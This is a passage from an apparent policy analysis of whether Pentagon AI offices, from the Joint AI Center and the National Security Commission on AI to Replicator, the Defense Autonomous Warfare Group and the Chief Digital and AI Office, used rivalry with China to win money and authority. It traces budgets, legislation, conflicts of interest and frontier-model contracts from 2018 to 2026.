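The center's budget grew quickly, which fits the prediction that funding rises with the framing, but the growth was largely in line with an earlier forecast. ExecutiveGov reported that the June 2018 request put the center's cost at up to $1.75 billion over seven years. That averages $250 million a year, almost exactly what the center had by fiscal 2020. Officials made the forecast before they published the paragraph about China and before the commission existed. Concern about China may have helped them win approval for the plan, but there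 is no sign that the later talk of rivalry raised the budget above the forecast.

### Powers from Congress

Congress added to the center's authority in two steps. The first, section 238 of the fiscal 2019 defense act, required the Pentagon to coordinate its work on AI. Jack Shanahan said his staff had used some of the section's language to define the center's role, although Patrick Shanahan had signed the center's founding memo before the act became law.

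In the fiscal 2021 act, Congress moved responsibility for the center from the chief information officer to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave the center a board of advisers, and let its director award up to $75 million a year in new contracts. Before that, the center had relied on other offices to do its buying. The commission contributed to at least some of these changes.

### Fifteen commissioners

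Leaders of congressional committees and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the members. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* lists all 15. The list below gives each member's position at the time or best-known earlier position.

| Background | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Eric Schmidt, chair (former chief executive of Google); Safra Catz (Oracle); Andrew Jassy (Amazon Web Services); Eric Horvitz (Microsoft); Andrew Moore (Google Cloud) |
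| Defense and intelligence | Robert Work, vice chair (former Deputy Secretary of Defense); Katharina McFarland (former Pentagon acquisition official); Jason Matheny (former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm); Chris Darby and Gilman Louie (current and first heads of In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of the CIA and other agencies) |
| Research institutions | Steve Chien (NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory); Kenneth Ford (Institute for Human and Machine Cognition); José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University); William Mark (SRI International) |
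| Communications regulation | Mignon Clyburn (former member of the Federal Communications Commission) |

Two-thirds of the commission's members came from companies that sold computing to the government or from the agencies that bought it. Members differed in their views on danger. Matheny, for example, had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction.

Congress directed the commission to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for the country's security and defense needs, as quoted in NSCAI's *The Final Report*. The commission did recommend safeguards, but this mandate left it little room to advise the government to hold AI back.

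People who would benefit from the commission's advice helped to prepare it. Shanahan's center served as the commission's point of contact in the Pentagon. Departments lent the commission civilian and military staff, and members of Congress and their aides worked closely with it, according to NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*. The commission then recommended moving the center higher in the Pentagon hierarchy and, in NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, creating a $100 million fund for the center to buy commercial AI for business uses. The commissioners may well have thought the center deserved both.

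### "We must win"

In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, commissioners Schmidt and Work explicitly framed AI as a contest with China: "We must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China." They called China a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some, and said they took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They also described the contest as one of values, because China's government was using AI for repression and surveillance. However, they supported countries racing "together with partners" toward goals such as vaccines.

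The commissioners had a wide range of technology in mind, from tools for disinformation and cyberattacks to cheap drones with added software. Frontier AI in today's sense barely existed, but the commission's list of research that civilian agencies should fund included progress toward "more general AI" that could learn efficiently, reason about causes and carry knowledge from one task to another. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) justifies the list by future national security and economic growth. The list also includes better ways to predict and control the behavior of AI systems. The commissioners recognized the risk, but treated control as a research problem for the United States to solve while pursuing the lead in AI.

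The commission came closer than any other office or panel before 2022 to fulfilling the third prediction, that officials would extend the framing of AI as a contest with China to the most capable general-purpose systems.

The commissioners wanted spending on civilian AI research to rise from about $1 billion in fiscal 2020 to $2 billion in fiscal 2022, and then to double every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. They proposed that the Pentagon spend $8 billion a year on AI research and development. Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021) gives 2025 as the deadline for the defense target and about $1.5 billion as the starting point. Schmidt and Work called the combined $40 billion a "modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

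Four-fifths of that $40 billion would have gone to civilian research. This suggests that the commission's constituency included universities, civilian science agencies and the companies that sell them computing, as well as defense officials who wanted larger budgets.

### From proposal to law

The commission did much of Congress's drafting. In March 2020, a year before its final report, it sent Congress a first set of proposals with legislative language attached. Four of them can be compared with the fiscal 2021 defense act, which became law on January 1, 2021.

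| Subject | What the commission proposed | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee on emerging technology | A committee with three chairs, the second-in-command from each of three bodies: the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the national intelligence director's office | Section 236: the Secretary of Defense "may" set up a committee, with no seat reserved for the national intelligence director's office |
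| National AI Research Resource (shared computing and data for researchers) | A task force to study it, and a pilot program | The task force |
| Joint AI Center | Its director reports to the Secretary of Defense | Section 232: the Deputy Secretary is responsible for the center |
| Civilian AI research | $2 billion for fiscal 2021, double the previous level | Authorization for more research at several agencies, with the actual money left to appropriators |

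The link between the commission's proposals and the act is clearest for the steering committee, because its proposed name and two of its three proposed chairs reappear in the act. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) presented their recommendations to a House Armed Services subcommittee that September in *Joint Written Testimony*. The commission then publicly urged Congress to keep the committee in the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations*. The commission only partly succeeded. Congress made the committee optional, and in March 2021 the commissioners were still recommending the version with three chairs.

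The evidence for the research resource is nearly as good. The commission proposed a task force by that name in March, and Congress created one in the same annual bill. However, the commissioners argued for it mostly on the grounds that academic researchers could not afford the computing power and data they needed. China was a background concern, as it was in everything the commission wrote.

The change in the center's reporting line is weaker evidence of the commission's influence. Congress had the center report to a more senior official, as the commissioners wanted, but not the one they had proposed. Legislators could have decided on this without the commission, since the usual way to help a struggling Pentagon office is to give it a more senior boss.

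The increase in civilian research funding may only have coincided with the commission's advice. In February 2020, the White House proposed doubling the funding by 2022, a month before the commission asked Congress to double it immediately. The commission acknowledged the White House proposal in its report. The commission had also called for more investment in November 2019, so it may have influenced that proposal, but the order of events doesn't show whether it did.

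After winning these provisions, the commission sought more. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, said after the final report that the commissioners would spend six months trying to add further proposals to the next defense act and would work with the Joint AI Center on them, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

### Less success with money

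Congress spent about $3.3 billion on civilian AI research in fiscal 2025, according to CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*. That was more than three times the 2020 level but only about a fifth of the $16 billion the commission had said was necessary that year to stay ahead.

A bipartisan group of senators endorsed the $32 billion target in May 2024. Their report, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (Senate AI Working Group, 2024), encourages appropriators to reach it "as soon as possible" and to consider emergency money in the meantime. That September, Schmidt's next organization, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), was still measuring the shortfall. SCSP (2024) points out that the government spends about $32 billion on biomedical research, which makes the target seem less arbitrary but doesn't show that AI needs the same amount.

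Defense spending is harder to compare because officials count AI in different ways. For fiscal 2021 the Pentagon requested $800 million to develop AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy, but neither figure covered much of the research in the services' own laboratories. For fiscal 2024 it requested $1.8 billion for AI. All of these requests were far below $8 billion.

The commission joined an existing coalition in favor of federal aid for chip manufacturing. Schmidt and Work warned that a single plant 110 miles from China made most of the world's most advanced chips, and they asked for perhaps $35 billion to revive American manufacturing, including $15 billion in federal grants. In 2022 Congress provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives in the CHIPS and Science Act. It is impossible to say how many votes the commission added. Chip companies had been lobbying for such a law, senators had introduced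 one in 2020, and a chip shortage, which Schmidt and Work themselves mentioned, had stopped American car factories.

The commission had more success changing lines of authority than increasing funding. It could get a new committee or reporting line into a bill that Congress passes every year, with almost no new spending. A $32 billion research budget would have required cutting other spending or adding to the deficit, and calling China a threat did not persuade appropriators to do either. The small provisions might also have passed with a less dramatic argument, because few legislators would bother to oppose a task force.

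### Conflicts of interest

Critics thought the commissioners stood to gain from their own advice. Catz and Jassy ran businesses that sold cloud computing to the government, and Horvitz and Moore worked for two of their competitors. The commission recommended shared cloud computing for researchers across the country. Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban* named Schmidt, Jassy and Catz when it reported that the panel opposed a ban on autonomous weapons.

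CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected with him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. A spokesperson replied that Schmidt had followed all the rules, and CNBC did not show that he had broken any.

The commissioners' best defense was that they knew the subject. Schmidt and Work wrote in their letter that the business leaders on the panel had seen large institutions adopt AI and were therefore frustrated with slow progress in government. Schmidt and Work also worried that only "a few big companies and powerful states" would be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs. The shared research resource was meant to help everyone else.

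This is a reasonable defense of having some executives on the panel, but it doesn't explain why Congress needed people from four rival cloud companies, or why the chair should have kept investing in the field. A good purpose also doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since universities would probably have spent much of their new federal computing budgets with those same companies. None of this shows that the executives invented the concern about China. A seller gains from a larger market whatever the reason for it, and the career defense officials on the panel were at least as worried about China as the executives.

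### Ethics and the phrase "arms race"

The claim's fourth prediction is that these offices would give less weight to dangers that countries share. The center does better on this than the claim predicts. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, becoming the first military to do so, MilitarySpot reported. Under the principles, its AI systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles and put the Joint AI Center in charge of coordinating work on them.

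The principles apply only to American systems, and a military that wants to win would want weapons that work anyway. But in the 2018 strategy, officials had already looked beyond the department. They promised to work on "both near- and long-term AI safety", to share safety procedures so that other countries would use AI responsibly, and to build channels between militaries. They also promised an international research agenda to reduce the chance of "misperception, miscalculation, or accidents". These promises suggest that officials were not thinking only in terms of a race.

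Jack Shanahan also disliked the arms race metaphor, and told reporters in August 2019 that he saw a strategic competition with China instead. He still framed AI as a rivalry, though in milder terms. At the same briefing he said he did not want a future in which America's potential adversaries had a fully AI-enabled force and the United States did not. The difference in framing matters in practice because competitors can agree on rules while they compete. Shanahan, now retired from the Air Force, has taken part in unofficial talks about AI between American and Chinese experts, the subject of CNAS's *An Inside Look at Track 2 AI Meetings* (2026).

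### Talking to China and Russia

The commission said more than the center did about dangers the United States shared with its rivals. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* warns that unchecked global use of autonomous weapons could cause unintended escalation. The commissioners wanted the government to discuss AI in its existing security talks with Russia and to set up similar talks with China, which had resisted them for nearly a decade but seemed increasingly interested. In these talks, each side could explain where it thought an ordinary conflict might get out of hand. The commissioners also wanted the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to develop ways to verify compliance with future arms control agreements, which they thought was impossible with the technology of the time.

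The National Security Commission on AI stopped short of recommending a ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that a treaty would deny the United States and its allies useful weapons, while promises from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*.

Yet the commissioners also asked the United States to seek pledges from both countries that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and admitted that nobody could verify those pledges either. The two positions can be reconciled because a country that gives up autonomous weapons may lose a battle to one that cheats, while keeping people in charge of its nuclear weapons requires it to give up much less. It also has its own reasons not to let a software error start a war. The commissioners compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which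 each side would build a risky system mainly out of fear that the other was building one.

The nuclear proposal fared better than the $32 billion proposal. The Biden administration committed to human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As with the chip law, the commission does not automatically deserve credit for this. By its own account, human control was already American policy.

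## Replicator and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, 2023 to 2026

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks named China from the start when she announced a program called Replicator, whereas the founders of Maven and the Joint AI Center had written vaguely about competitors. In a speech to a defense industry association on August 28, 2023, she said Replicator would help overcome China's biggest advantage, "which is mass. More ships. More missiles. More people." The Pentagon planned to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*.

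The Defense Innovation Unit (2023), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology and ran Replicator, gave the same reason when it invited companies to take part that November. If citing China brings a program funding, Replicator should have been well funded.

### Cheap enough to lose

Hicks wanted "attritable" systems, meaning ones cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. She wanted platforms that were "small, smart, cheap, and many" to supplement the Pentagon's usual ones, which she described as "large, exquisite, expensive, and few".

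The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains the reasoning behind Replicator. A military that spreads its strength over thousands of small machines leaves its enemy without a few valuable targets to hit. It also makes defense more expensive than attack. If the enemy fires a $1 million missile to shoot down a $100,000 drone, it spends $900,000 more than the drone cost, and it may run out of missiles before the attacker runs out of drones.

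Officials also drew on the war in Ukraine, where observers thought the Ukrainians were using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month against a larger Russian force. Drones in the Pacific would have to travel much farther, which weakens the comparison. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the chosen systems had enough range and could operate in the region's weather.

The Pentagon released few details, citing security. It confirmed that it had chosen AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a small flying weapon that circles an area and then dives onto a target, and three other aircraft, two from Anduril and one from Performance Drone Works. It reportedly also picked an undersea drone. Seven more companies were to supply software for autonomy and control. In September 2024 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin added a second round, Replicator 2, for defenses against small drones.

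### Finding the money

Nine days after the announcement, Hicks said that Replicator was "not a new program of record" and that the Pentagon would not ask for new money in fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). She could hardly have kept her deadline otherwise, because a program that entered the ordinary budget process in August 2023 would have received its first money around October 2025, two months too late.

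Officials therefore asked Congress to let them take money from other accounts, and later sought annual funds.

| Fiscal year of the money | Method | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Request, sent in January 2024, to shift money from other accounts | $300 million |
| 2024 | Appropriation | $200 million |
| 2025 | Request | $500 million |

Even if Congress had granted all of this, Replicator would have received $1 billion over three years. The 2025 request was about 0.06 percent of the department's funding that year.

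Legislators did not dispute the argument about China. In October 2023 Mike Gallagher, who chaired a House Armed Services subcommittee, opened a hearing by calling "sheer mass" the Chinese Communist Party's greatest asymmetric advantage. According to the committee's transcript, he asked what Replicator was and whether it could work. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told the subcommittee that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting a timetable like Replicator's except in very limited circumstances.

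Four months later, Ken Calvert, the chief House defense appropriator, was "generally supportive of the concept" but still trying to understand how much money Replicator needed, his spokesman said in Defense Daily's *Congress Considering DoD Reprogramming to Ramp Up, Accelerate Replicator*. Other members complained that they could not get information.

Some observers worried that Replicator would take money from munitions and long-range anti-ship missiles, which American commanders in the Pacific also wanted. Officials can't justify funding one program over another just by citing the rivalry with China when both are meant for fighting China, as these drones and missiles were.

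### Hundreds by the deadline

The program's two-year deadline passed in August 2025. T.S. Allen, who had directed the drone half of the program until earlier that summer, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and suggested there were "thousands more on contract", according to DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number supplied is classified, but The Washington Times (2025) also concluded that it was in the hundreds. The headline of Maher (2025) quotes Allen as saying "mission accomplished". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Congress in June that the program had made "enormous strides", according to Responsible Statecraft.

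Replicator therefore missed its target, probably by a wide margin. Supporters say its more important purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys technology. Officials did list that among their aims, but Hicks had set a numerical target and a deadline only for the drones.

Some of the problems were technical. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, cites a September 26 Wall Street Journal report that several of the chosen systems had repeatedly failed in tests. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* adds that some systems were unfinished or only concepts when officials looked at them, and others cost too much to build in large numbers or worked badly with existing command systems. Officials also failed to buy software that could direct a large swarm of different drones.

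The same article blames the lack of a budget line, which forced officials to keep moving money around and irritated Congress. Aditi Kumar, a former deputy head of the Defense Innovation Unit, defended the effort to the Journal, in remarks quoted by the radio station WJBC: "We wanted to fill gaps and create a more competitive marketplace." She thought the Pentagon should now scale up what worked, and that a handover was natural.

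### Two successors and a confusing name

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved all of Replicator's drone work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, within US Special Operations Command. The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the "entire Replicator portfolio" had moved, although Hegseth had already given Replicator 2 to a separate counter-drone task force in August. The Journal reported that the new group had less than two years to deliver.

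Major General Steven Marks, its director, described the group to the Senate Armed Services Committee on March 5, 2026. Operators and engineers work side by side, try out new systems and revise them as problems appear. At the same hearing, Roger Wicker, the committee's Republican chairman, explained that the group would lead on larger attack drones and small uncrewed boats. Another program, Drone Dominance, was buying drones that weigh less than 20 pounds. (Budget officials later used "Drone Dominance" as the heading for most of the group's money, which makes the documents hard to follow.)

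The Drone Dominance program had $1.1 billion to spend over 18 months, slightly more than officials had sought for Replicator in total, and its manager, Travis Metz, had the money before he started. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), Metz said that 25 companies had just finished competing in tests that soldiers ran and scored, and that the winners would get orders for 30,000 small attack drones within days. These drones were simpler than Replicator's, but Replicator had shown that placing orders did not guarantee deliveries.

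### The 2027 request

Wicker asked Owen West, another Drone Dominance official, where the Pentagon would find money for the larger drones. When West repeated the question, Wicker told him he was "looking at them," meaning the senators.

In April 2026, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for fiscal 2027, about 242 times the $225.9 million the group received in fiscal 2026. This appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

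Some documents give the request as $53.6 billion because they cover only one-time money. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* explains that officials wanted that amount from a reconciliation bill and put another $1 billion in the annual base budget.

The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists a third, confusingly similar number, $54.0 billion, for autonomous and remotely operated systems across the whole Pentagon, including the services' own. It separately lists $20.6 billion for defenses against drones. The two add up to $74.6 billion, which is the "$75 billion for drones" in the headlines.

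The Department of War's overview of its mandatory request divides the $53.6 billion as follows.

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying drones and other uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion | 31% |
| Defenses against drones at more than 250 sites | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Logistics, such as leased sites and thousands of container platforms | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy: software that lets different machines work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
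| Training, exercises and personnel | $4.3 billion | 8% |

The growth factor of 242 may overstate the increase for two reasons. The counter-drone task force leads the work on defenses, so the group probably would not control that $14.4 billion. Without it, the request is $40.2 billion, or 178 times the 2026 figure. Wicker also spoke of "significant funding" for the group in the 2025 reconciliation law. If the $225.9 million leaves out some of that money, the true increase would be smaller still, though very large on any plausible assumption.

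Defense One doubts that an office of this size has enough contracting officers, lawyers and managers to commit $54.6 billion in a year. One-time money would have eased the problem, because the group could have taken up to five years to commit it. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped to present the request, said the group would not buy "one set baseline" forever but would keep developing new versions. This is a sensible way to buy drones that may soon be obsolete, but it makes it hard to say in advance what the money is for.

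### What Congress offered

Officials had relied on a bill that did not exist for 98.2 percent of the request. House appropriators offered the group $1 billion in June, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). That equaled the base request. A Congressional Research Service comparison of the bills shows that the armed services committees of both chambers proposed to authorize the same amount.

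Section 837 of the Senate version would limit the group's funds and the Defense Secretary's travel money until the Pentagon submitted reports that earlier defense acts require. Legislators had complained about missing information since Replicator's first months.

In November, Senate appropriators went further and proposed $3 billion of "additional discretionary funding" for the group, to bring more of the drone work into the annual budget. The word "additional" suggests that this would be on top of the $1 billion in the base request, for a total of $4 billion.

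| | Amount | Share of the request | Multiple of 2026 funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole 2027 request | $54.6 billion | 100% | 242 |
| Part that needed a reconciliation bill | $53.6 billion | 98.2% | 237 |
| Base request, and the House figure | $1 billion | 1.8% | 4.4 |
| Senate appropriators' addition | $3 billion | 5.5% | 13 |
| Senate addition plus the base request | $4 billion | 7.3% | 18 |

On the most generous reading, the Senate Appropriations Committee would fund about one dollar in every fourteen requested. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group might not control all of that money, because the committee spread its drone funding across the military services.

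Congress has enacted none of these amounts. Senate appropriators were already doubtful in June about another reconciliation bill for defense (Novelly 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). The group's request alone would have used almost nine-tenths of the $60 billion in the House's July budget resolution. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* on November 23 that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate defense appropriations subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, and annual funding was still unsettled.

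At the 2026 rate, the group would get about $45 million for the ten weeks of the current stopgap, plus whatever it has left from the 2025 law.

### Did naming China help?

Replicator fit the claim's first prediction, that founding papers name a rival, better than any earlier program did. It fit the second prediction, that funding rises as officials emphasize the contest with China, much less well. Officials talked most about China in 2023 and 2024, when they were seeking a few hundred million dollars a year. When they later requested $54.6 billion, they were talking mostly about other countries.

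Marks (2026) did not mention China in his prepared statement, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base*. His example of a dangerous opponent was Rubicon, a Russian unit that hunts artillery and supply depots behind Ukrainian lines. In comments to DefenseScoop (2026), Whitney also cited Ukraine to defend the 2027 request. The Overview Book lists the drone money under rebuilding the military and its suppliers. Its list of items to deter China consists of bases, exercises and other activities in the Pacific, and aid for Taiwan.

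Perhaps officials were only following the administration's tone. Its 2026 defense strategy still gives high priority to deterring China, but "Through Strength, Not Confrontation", and cites President Trump's goal of a stable and fair relationship. Some of the justification for the drones is also classified and may well discuss China. But even if officials did tone down the rivalry to suit the President, they still asked for 242 times as much money without invoking it.

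China was more prominent in Congress. Wicker opened the March hearing by saying that Chinese companies, helped by tens of billions of dollars in subsidies, had captured more than 90 percent of the world market for small civilian drones. American drones cost 5 to 25 times as much. He also noted that the 2025 reconciliation law had set aside $2.5 billion for small drones. Wicker was describing a contest with China over factories, motors and batteries, and his argument largely didn't depend on whether the drones contained AI.

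The failure of the big request is only limited evidence that the rivalry framing was weak. Calvert and the Senate appropriators objected to one-time money for many programs, including munitions that officials had also justified by pointing to China. No committee rejected the group's base request. If officials had asked for $10 billion in annual money, Congress might have granted a good part of it, and the framing would look more powerful. The framing could not overcome a dispute about procedure, but the case doesn't show how it would have fared in an ordinary budget.

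Even the $1 billion that the House supports would more than quadruple the group's funding in a year when the Pentagon asked for 44 percent more overall. The best explanation for the group's larger increase is probably that drones had proved effective in war. Jack Reed, the committee's top Democrat, said at the March hearing that they accounted for more than half of battlefield casualties in Ukraine. A few days earlier, American forces in Iran had used one-way attack drones in combat for the first time. The drone, called LUCAS, was a copy of Iran's Shahed.

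Replicator never had much support inside the Pentagon, but its successor may soon have a lot. On April 29 Hegseth said the department would shortly announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, according to Inside Government Contracts. A sub-unified command is a permanent headquarters under one of the combatant commands. The Senate Armed Services Committee would go further and permit a full combatant command for robotic systems under a four-star general, according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). A four-star general could argue for drones every year, citing whichever opponent most worried Congress at the time.

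### What drones have to do with frontier AI

Drone autonomy software has so far had very little to do with frontier AI models. It helps a drone hold its course when an enemy jams its navigation signals, recognize a vehicle, or avoid hitting nearby drones. It usually has to run on a small onboard computer, because jamming can also cut the link to an operator. Frontier models are much larger and run mainly in data centers. Software can be good at steering a boat without depending on a model that is good at writing computer code, and the reverse is also true.

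The two could come closer in swarms, in which machines divide a task among themselves. The Congressional Research Service thinks swarming would probably require further advances in AI, communications, or both. The $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy includes "intent-based tasking", in which a commander states a goal and software assigns tasks to the machines. A language model might help interpret the commander's order, but budget officials do not say they plan to use one. According to Defense One, LUCAS is to get Hivemind, specialized piloting software from Shield AI.

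Officials sometimes grouped AI and autonomy together. Marks told senators that "artificial intelligence and autonomy" offered the United States a military advantage that would last a generation. In the mandatory request, budget officials put the $53.6 billion for drones and $46 billion for AI computing under one heading, "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", which totaled $102.5 billion. More than half of that total was for drones, defenses against them, and the containers and crews to support them, though someone who read only the heading might think all of it was for AI.

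The mixing was superficial, though. The same officials justified the drones by citing "lessons learned from recent conflicts" and the computing by citing strategic advantage and lower costs. They also counted AI and autonomous systems separately in the Overview Book. News outlets were often less precise. DroneXL wrote of "AI-enabled drones" and WJBC of "AI-powered" ones, and neither distinguished a drone's guidance software from frontier models.

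This history therefore gives almost no support to the claim's third prediction, that an office applies the rivalry framing to frontier AI. Hicks argued about the number of ships and missiles, and Wicker about the price of drones. The people who run the group have a stake in a contest over autonomous weapons. They would have good reason to resist a treaty that banned swarms, but a limit on training frontier models would not affect most of what they want to buy.

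Marks did not discuss accidents or escalation in his prepared statement. The omission is weak evidence about attitudes to frontier AI, but swarms carry their own dangers, which more than one country might share. Defense One points out that a person cannot meaningfully supervise thousands of weapons at once, and that the Pentagon was seeking the money before it had settled the rules for using the weapons. Frontier models entered the argument over autonomous weapons through a separate dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which the Congressional Research Service covers in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

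## The Chief Digital and AI Office, now the Super Intelligence Office, 2022 to 2026

Replicator's drones had little to do with frontier AI, but frontier AI is now central to the work of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Its staff buy frontier models, write much of the department's AI policy and run a website that gives more than a million military and civilian employees access to chatbots. If Pentagon officials did acquire a stake in treating frontier AI as a contest between states, evidence of it should be easiest to find in this office.

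### Merging four organizations

At the end of 2021, four organizations near the top of the Pentagon worked on data and AI: the Joint AI Center; the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software engineers; the Chief Data Officer; and Advana, a data analysis program in the comptroller's office. They were already working together, according to the history on CDAO's website.

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks merged them in three steps. Two of her memos, collected in the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), set out the plan.

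1. On December 8, 2021, Hicks created the post of Chief Digital and AI Officer, reporting directly to her, and gave an adviser until mid-January to plan the new office.
2. On February 1, 2022, the office started work under an acting head, John Sherman. Hicks added Advana to the merger that day.
3. On June 1, 2022, the office reached full operation. The other three organizations stopped operating independently, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability*.

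The law prevented a complete merger because it required the Chief Data Officer to report through the department's chief information officer. Hicks could only "operationally align" that post with the new office while her staff drafted a proposed change to the law for Congress. The office still started with considerable powers. It inherited the Joint AI Center's acquisition authority and the right to see all of the department's data, and it could ask for exemptions from department rules that slowed it down.

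Hicks justified all this on management grounds. In the first memo she wrote that "stronger alignment and synchronization are needed to accelerate decision advantage", which roughly means making better decisions sooner than an opponent. In the second she wrote that the department had to use AI at the speed and scale "necessary to preserve military advantage". Both phrases imply a rival, but she named no country in either memo and did not mention competitors or adversaries.

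The omission counts against the claim's first prediction, that founding papers name a rival. Hicks did name China when she announced Replicator 20 months later, probably because the audience was different. She gave that speech to defense companies whose help she wanted, while the memos were orders to subordinates, who did not need persuading. Maven's supporters had also begun to talk about China when they were trying to persuade people outside the department.

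### Doubts about language models

The office's first permanent head, Craig Martell, had run machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft. ChatGPT appeared a few months after he arrived, and at a military technology conference in May 2023 he said he was "scared to death" of how people might use it. He thought it would be an excellent tool for disinformation because it wrote fluently and with authority even when it was wrong, so people would believe it. He wanted AI companies to provide ways of checking what their models produced.

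Martell also told an interviewer that the arms race metaphor was flawed because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, was not a single technology. He saw it as a set of tools that the department should test one use at a time.

The office formally began working on frontier models in August 2023, when Hicks set up Task Force Lima inside CDAO to find useful applications for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code, and to study the risks. Martell said at its launch that the department also had to consider how adversaries would use the technology. By November, officials had collected more than 180 possible uses, but Hicks said most commercial language models were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles.

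That month CDAO also issued a new strategy for data, analytics and AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says it replaced the 2018 AI strategy, the one with the paragraph about China and Russia. Officials still noted that China and other competitors intended to use AI for military advantage, but they devoted most of the new strategy to the basics and drew an "AI hierarchy of needs" with good data at the base.

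The office's conduct in these years doesn't fit the claim. Its head, Martell, publicly rejected the arms race metaphor and worried about disinformation, a danger that could affect any country, though his office's budget depended on the Pentagon's wanting more AI. Either he did not feel the pressure described in the claim, or it was too weak to matter.

### Agreements with four companies

The office grew more enthusiastic about frontier models before the administration changed. In December 2024 officials closed Task Force Lima and replaced it with a team run jointly with the Defense Innovation Unit to try out the models quickly. They planned to spend $100 million on this over fiscal 2024 and 2025.

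CDAO signed a much larger agreement with OpenAI in June 2025, and in July it announced three more, with Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, so the office could order up to $800 million of work in all. The companies were to build prototypes for combat and office tasks, including AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one.

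Doug Matty, who then led CDAO, said in an announcement that AI was helping the department "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries". He was applying a mild form of the rivalry framing to the frontier AI his office was buying. His statement comes closer to meeting the claim's third prediction than anything Maven's or Replicator's managers said, but it was one general sentence, and he did not argue that China would get ahead if the office failed to sign.

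Choosing four suppliers also made sense for reasons unrelated to China. A buyer that depends on one company has little power over price or terms, and nobody knew which company would have the best model a year later. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 showed the value of having other suppliers.

In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website where all of its roughly three million personnel could use generative AI, starting with a government version of Google's Gemini. The office later reported that a million people had used it and entered nearly 40 million prompts. That is an average of about 40 each, so many users may have tried it only a few times.

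### The office's money

Public figures show parts of the money for CDAO and the work around it, but they measure different things.

| Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2021 | $290 million (request) | The Joint AI Center, before the merger |
| Fiscal 2024 and 2025 | $100 million (planned spending) | Quick trials of generative AI |
| From mid-2025 | Up to $800 million (contract ceilings) | The four agreements with frontier AI companies |
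| Fiscal 2026 | $200 million (request) | AI and automation in the department's budget |

Adding these figures together or reading them as a rising annual budget would be a mistake, because the ceilings are maximums rather than amounts spent, and the last figure covers the whole department, not just the office.

For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, the first time they had their own budget line. This is the most widely quoted figure, but it is an even less useful measure of how much CDAO was rewarded for talking about rivals, because most of the money was for drones. MeriTalk reported that the total covered aircraft, ground vehicles, ships and undersea systems as well as software. The part specifically for AI and automation was $200 million, or 1.5 percent.

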